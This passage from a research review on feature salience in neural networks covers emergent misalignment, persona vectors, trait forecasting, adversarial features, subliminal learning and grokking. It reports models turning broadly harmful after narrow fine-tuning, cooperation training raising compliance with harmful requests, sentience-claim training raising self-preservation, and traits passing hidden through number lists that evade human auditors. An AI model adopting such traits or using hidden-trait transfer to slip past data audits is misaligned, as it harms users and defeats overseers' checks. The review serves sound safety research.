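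Salience in this model comes from observed choices rather than a separate measurement, as it did in the comparison of 37 text features. Each agent also had only one random seed. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' maze had suggested the opposite. Brown and Young attribute this to the known tendencies of convolutional networks, but the agents that seemed to prefer colour also used them. A salience ranking from one maze may therefore not apply to another.

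### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Language models can learn much broader traits than their training examples seem to teach. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code or give risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a result called *emergent misalignment*. Turner, Soligo and colleagues note in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected.

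The training data are confounded in these cases. If every example is a harmful answer to a financial question, "give harmful financial advice" and "give harmful advice" fit equally well. Questions on other subjects are the conflict cases, where the two rules lead to different answers. The general rule is simpler in one respect, because a model that follows it doesn't need to check whether a question is about finance.

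*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and others, which found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how low the training loss gets for a given amount of change to the weights. Stability is how little the loss rises when researchers disturb those weights.

Efficiency and stability can serve as measures of salience because they can be compared between two solutions without checking which one ordinary training produces. In a linear model, an output of 4 takes a weight of 1 if the feature's signal has size 4, and a weight of 2 if it has size 2. The larger feature is more efficient, so efficiency extends the idea of size to rules that no single direction represents. A stable solution occupies a larger region of the possible weights, which should make training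 more likely to find it. Scimeca and colleagues give a similar explanation of why networks prefer simple rules.

To compare the two solutions, researchers have to produce the narrow one deliberately, for example by penalizing changes to the model's answers on other subjects. The comparison also covers only one type of case, general against narrow, in which ordinary training usually finds the general solution. Better evidence that efficiency predicts which solution training finds would come from datasets where the narrow solution was more efficient and ordinary training found it.

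*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, gives indirect evidence that the general solution is efficient. They produced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by adding very small adapters to nine layers. Each adapter makes the simplest possible change to a weight matrix, reading one direction and writing to another.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule to look for a narrower solution. No schedule meaningfully reduced broad misalignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that training strongly favours the general solution, although they tried only one model and dataset.

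They also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but even those caused some. The general rule "give harmful advice" can't easily explain the effect of the highest-rated answers. Further training may weaken some of the safe behaviour the model had learned earlier.

How far misalignment spreads also depends on what a model has already learned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining data of small models trained on artificial tasks. Its results suggest that, when a task was hard to learn, misalignment spread to other areas only if pretraining had included enough misaligned examples of that task. This is some evidence that a model is more likely to adopt a general pattern if the pattern is made easier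 to extract. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily on test prompts whose underlying structure resembles that of the training prompts.

### Forecasting changes in a trait

*Persona vectors* might help trainers predict which traits a dataset will change before they use it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the mean difference in activations between replies that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and replies that don't.

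*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that these directions form early. Adding a vector from a partly pretrained model to the activations of the finished assistant still changed how strongly the assistant showed the trait. A trainer could therefore measure the direction before fine-tuning and use it to screen the data, by calculating

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\phi(x_i, y_i) - \phi(x_i, \hat y_i)\bigr)\cdot\frac{v}{|v|}$$

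where *v* is the persona vector, φ gives the activations, $y_i$ is the training reply to prompt $x_i$, and $\hat y_i$ is the reply that the model would have given. If *P* is 3 for sycophancy and 0.5 for cruelty, we would expect sycophancy to increase more. But *P* mixes how strongly the data show a trait with how large the trait's direction is. A successful forecast would be useful to a trainer without showing that salience was responsible.

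In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested several other ways to forecast such changes. They increased each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, in three models with up to 120 billion parameters, and measured the effect on the other 23. Their methods for increasing a trait included prompt instructions, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and GRPO with a reward for showing the trait. The table shows how well each forecast matched the side effects of fine-tuning.

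| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the observed side effects |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning other models on the same trait | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Training the same model on the trait with GRPO | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecasts | 0.35 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
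| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |
| The side effect in the opposite direction (B on A) | 0.18 |

Some side effects were worrying. Fine-tuning for cooperation made all three models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased its tendency towards self-preservation.

The third row shows that many side effects hardly depended on the trait being trained. In the nine-billion-parameter assistant, the average change pointed strongly towards the model as it was before assistant training. This supports the suggestion that further training partly undoes earlier training. A forecast should therefore be more accurate than one based on this general drift alone before anyone credits its accuracy to the salience of particular traits.

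For GRPO, the best predictor was again the effect of the same training on other models, with a correlation of 0.63. The side effect in the opposite direction came next, at 0.56, although it had been the worst predictor for fine-tuning. GRPO and fine-tuning also produced different side effects, so how readily a policy takes on a trait seems to depend on how it is trained. The reinforcement learning was brief, at most 15 updates, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once.

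One of the theories Claude was told to assume was that training picks up the simplest feature that fits the data, such as tone or format. None of the theories clearly improved on the forecasts Claude made without one. But Claude had to judge which feature was simplest from descriptions and sample questions, so a measured code length or mean difference might still improve the forecasts.

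## Faint or slow features that do drive behaviour

Some features control a network's behaviour even though people can't see them or the network learns them late. Both kinds seem to contradict the claim that low-salience features seldom drive generalization, though a feature that is faint to people can be prominent to a model. A feature that is obvious to people can also be faint to a model, as with the outrageous lies that hardly moved the probes in the 37-feature comparison.

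### Image patterns that people can't see

An *adversarial example* is an input with a small change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes often contain real features of the wrong class. These features predict the label in ordinary photographs, but people don't notice them. The researchers call them *non-robust features* because a small change to the image can reverse them. To test the idea, they built a training set that looks mislabelled.

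1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.
2. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a new class for it, such as frog.
3. Change the pixels slightly until the network classifies the image as a frog.
4. Label the image "frog", although it still looks like a dog.
5. Train a new network on the relabelled images and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

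In one version they chose each new class at random, so the visible object did not predict the label. In the other, they gave each class a fixed replacement, so every dog might be labelled "frog", for example.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

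*Accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet has nine groups of animals.*

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks were trained without any correctly labelled images, so they must have learned something about frogs from pixel changes that a person would overlook.

In the version with fixed labels, the visible dog and the faint frog pattern both predict the label "frog" during training. The two kinds of feature conflict on an ordinary photograph of a dog, where the visible features predict "frog" and the faint ones predict "dog". The network's answer matched the faint features on 43.7% of the test images and the visible features on 16.2%.

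Networks could learn the visible features. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with pixel changes made using a network trained to resist adversarial examples. These changes rarely altered that network's predictions, so they contained little information about the new class. Networks trained on these images followed the visible object on 65.5% of the test images and the original class on 5.8%.

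Networks also seem to use non-robust features in ordinary training. The researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the features that the resistant network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% accuracy on normal photographs and 48.2% on photographs with a small adversarial change, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for the original images.

### On which scale are these features faint?

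Non-robust features are faint in the pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the researchers limited the total length of each change to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly, alters each number by about 0.009, or about two of the 256 brightness levels on a screen. But many tiny changes can add up. If a unit in the network adds the numbers with weights of 1 and −1, and each number's change has the same sign as its weight, the unit's value rises by about 28. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by 0.5.

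A non-robust feature may also have little noise around it. In the earlier example with noise, feature A had a mean difference of 4 and a standard deviation of 4, while B had a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise-corrected probe gives B eight times as much weight per unit of activation as A. An adversary starting from the average of one class must move 10 units along A's direction to change the probe's answer, but only 1.25 units along B's. B is therefore less robust than A, and the probe relies on it more.

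Ilyas and colleagues prove a similar result for two normally distributed classes. In their model, training against adversarial changes makes the classifier act as if the noise were more nearly equal in all directions. Sadeghi and Becker's constant λ has a similar effect on a probe.

Order of learning gives a different answer from the noise correction. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the predictions of very wide networks into the eigenfunctions of their neural tangent kernel. The features that survived small changes to the image mostly had the largest eigenvalues, so these networks learn them first. Other features, with smaller eigenvalues, were useful but not robust. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) includes a proof that the features with the kernel's largest eigenvalues are more robust.

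If the same ranking holds for the relabelled images, the kernel measure predicts the wrong winner in the contest with fixed labels. The ranking may not hold, because Tsilivis and Kempe studied ordinary photographs, while step 3 strengthens the faint features. Computing the eigenvalues on the relabelled images would show whether it does. Another fair test would be to compare how many examples a network needs to learn each feature alone, since the published accuracies come only from fully trained networks.

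Not every adversarial change contains a feature. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Such bugs can't explain the relabelling result, because the new networks in that experiment did learn to classify ordinary photographs.

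*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small but highly predictive parts of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire another model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In their main experiment, a *teacher* model received an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded replies that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a *student* on the remaining lists. The student was a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. When they asked it for its favourite animal, it often answered "owl". *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the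 filter removed 23–38% of the number data, and that traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers train the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher told to love cats. A student trained with a rank-1 adapter, which allows only the simplest kind of change to each weight matrix, named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change freely.

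Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason why the student should start from the same model as the teacher. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the starting model's by a small amount Δ, and the matrix *J* describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student trains on the squared difference, one step of gradient descent changes its weights by

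$$\delta = \eta\,J^\top J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,|J\Delta|^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different weights has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its instructions.

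In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the starting model matters, using small language models whose history they could vary one part at a time. They compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
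|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can occur without a shared starting model, but it is then usually slight. The hidden signal is salient to one learner but faint to others given the same numbers.

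Part of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any other pattern in the lists. Students from three Pythia models still acquired 40–92% of the original effect, though students from four OLMo models acquired only 5–36%. The signal is also concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that the five most revealing tokens in a sequence accounted for 67% of the total shift in probability caused by a preference for owls.

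### Does salience predict which preferences transfer?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute subliminal learning to a single direction in the activations, the mean difference between the model's activations with and without the teacher's instruction. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Fine-tuning shifted the student along a closely aligned direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of the acquired behaviour.

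Adding this direction to the activations changes many outputs at once, including both the numbers and the answers about animals. The student learns the direction by imitating the numbers, which also changes its answers about animals.

On this account, researchers can measure salience before training the student. Blank and colleagues added each animal's direction to the original model and recorded how often the model then named that animal. Across 16 animals, this frequency correlated at 0.75 with how often the trained student named the animal. Four animals whose directions had no effect on the original model did not transfer at all. The peacock was an exception, because it had a strong direction but did not transfer after two passes through the data, though it did after ten.

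This supports the claim, since the preferences that transfer are those with a strong effect inside the model. However, Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, the strength of this effect no longer predicted transfer once they allowed for how strongly the teacher showed the preference. A student may simply acquire more of a preference from a more biased teacher.

Other limits on transfer suggest that the student learns only what is already prominent to it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none for more complex biases such as "AI is superior to humans". In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher told to like emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". Green may be more salient than emerald, but confirming that would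 require a separate measurement.

Simplicity may explain why the training method matters so much. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had concluded that the effect depends on low-rank adapters and is strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues found that this pattern came from using one learning rate for all ranks. When they used a suitable learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks worked best. Given 500,000 different lists, even students trained by updating all their weights acquired the preference strongly.

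Penalties on large weight changes had a similar effect. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 adapter barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with one it acquired the preference about as well as an unpenalized rank-8 adapter, or better. Feng and colleagues suggest that adopting the preference is a simple change that explains all the lists, while memorizing them gets harder with every new list, much as in the compression theory's crossover. In support of this, 40 passes through the same 10,000 lists affected high-rank students less than two passes through 25,800 different ones. But the researchers lack an independent measure of how complex a preference is for a given student. "Simple" can't just mean low rank, because students that changed all their weights also acquired the preference without making a low-rank change.

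A student can learn a preference partly as a response to the standard introduction in its training prompts. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, one student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the prompt began with that introduction, but in only 13% when it was missing.

### A slow rule that replaces memorization

The order in which a network learns two solutions also may not predict which one it ends up using. In *grokking*, which Power and colleagues described in 2021, a network first fits its training data perfectly but fails on new examples. Much later, although it has had almost no training errors left to correct, it starts to get them right.

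In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, in which 100 + 20 gives 7. A network can memorize the answer to each training pair or learn a general rule. They call the internal mechanism for each solution a *circuit*. Both circuits fit the training data, so finding out which one controls the network's answers requires testing it on pairs it has not seen.

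Their explanation depends on *weight decay*, a common training method that penalizes large weights. The network minimizes

$$\text{error on the training data} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,|\theta|^2$$

where θ is the list of all weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A circuit is more *efficient* if it needs smaller weights to produce an equally confident answer.

In a simple two-layer network, doubling all the weights quadruples both the output and the squared size of the weights, so the two grow in proportion. Suppose the rule requires a squared size of 1 per unit of output and memorization requires 4. An output of 5 then requires a squared size of 20 by memorization alone, 12.5 if memorization and the rule each supply half, and 5 by the rule alone. The network can therefore keep reducing its loss by shifting from memorization to the rule, even when it already answers the training examples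 correctly.

The delay arises because the rule is slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with one adjustable strength for each circuit. When the rule was efficient but slow, memorization dominated first and the rule took over later. When the rule and memorization were equally fast, accuracy on new examples improved at once. When the rule was slow and inefficient, it never took over.

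Order of learning predicts that the learner will rely on memorization, whereas efficiency predicts that it will rely on the rule. In many earlier examples, the two measures made the same prediction. In the linear model of language and code, for instance, the solution with the smallest weights gives language 0.9 of the output, the same share as ordinary training does.

Efficiency also explains why a network should memorize instead of using the slow rule when the dataset is small. The rule works for every pair, so adding data doesn't make it less efficient, whereas memorization has to store each new pair. Varma and colleagues checked this by measuring the two circuits in separate networks. They trained some on random labels, so that they could only memorize, and others on large training sets, so that they used almost only the rule. As predicted, memorization needed larger weights as the dataset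 grew, and the rule did not.

Memorization should then be more efficient below some critical amount of data. The researchers took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on a small subset of the data. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from perfect to nearly zero, which they call *ungrokking*. Changing the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy, as they had predicted from their theory. Near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 new networks settled on a mixture of the rule and memorization, and their accuracy on new pairs improved late but remained imperfect.

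Ungrokking is strong evidence against order of learning as a general measure of salience. The network had already learned the rule, and nothing in the smaller dataset contradicted it, but memorization still replaced it. Grokking shows the same in reverse, since the network memorizes first and the rule later replaces memorization.

The theory is incomplete, because grokking can also happen without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that ordinary gradient descent is also biased toward efficient circuits, but more weakly. They also expect fewer sudden changes in realistic tasks, where networks combine many circuits that vary widely in speed and efficiency.

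Memorization also isn't a competing feature like colour or language, since it relies on whatever identifies each example. Grokking therefore doesn't show that long training will make a network stop using a shortcut. A shortcut such as colour may be both quick to learn and efficient, in which case more training wouldn't favour a different feature.

### When a faint feature can win

Rare cues that predict the label perfectly can control a model's behaviour if no competing feature explains the same examples. Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers, is partly such a case, because nothing in the numbers favours a different animal. These cases limit the claim that salience predicts reliance to situations where a more salient alternative fits the data equally well.

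With more data or training, a learner can also come to rely on a slow feature. Feng and colleagues' unrestricted students acquired the preference only from a large dataset, and Varma and colleagues' networks kept the rule only when the dataset exceeded a critical size. A measure taken from a small sample or an early checkpoint may therefore rank two solutions correctly for that stage but not for the finished model.

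In other cases, salience is measured on the wrong scale. Non-robust features refute the claim that salience predicts reliance if salience means what people notice or how much the pixels change, but not if the measure accounts for noise. Similarly, a low-variance direction that controls the output could still score high on another measure of salience. Grokking refutes the claim if salience is measured by how early a feature is learned, but supports it if salience is measured by efficiency.

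A stronger counterexample would be a feature that several measures, taken on the same learner and data, rate as far less salient than an equally predictive competitor, but that still determines the learner's output when the two conflict. The image experiment with fixed labels comes closest. It would qualify if the visible features also turned out to be faster to learn and easier to extract from the relabelled images.

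How faint a feature is to people still matters to anyone who checks training data by reading it. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors of model-written data consider how developers will train on it, because the same lists of numbers can have almost no effect on one student and a strong effect on another.
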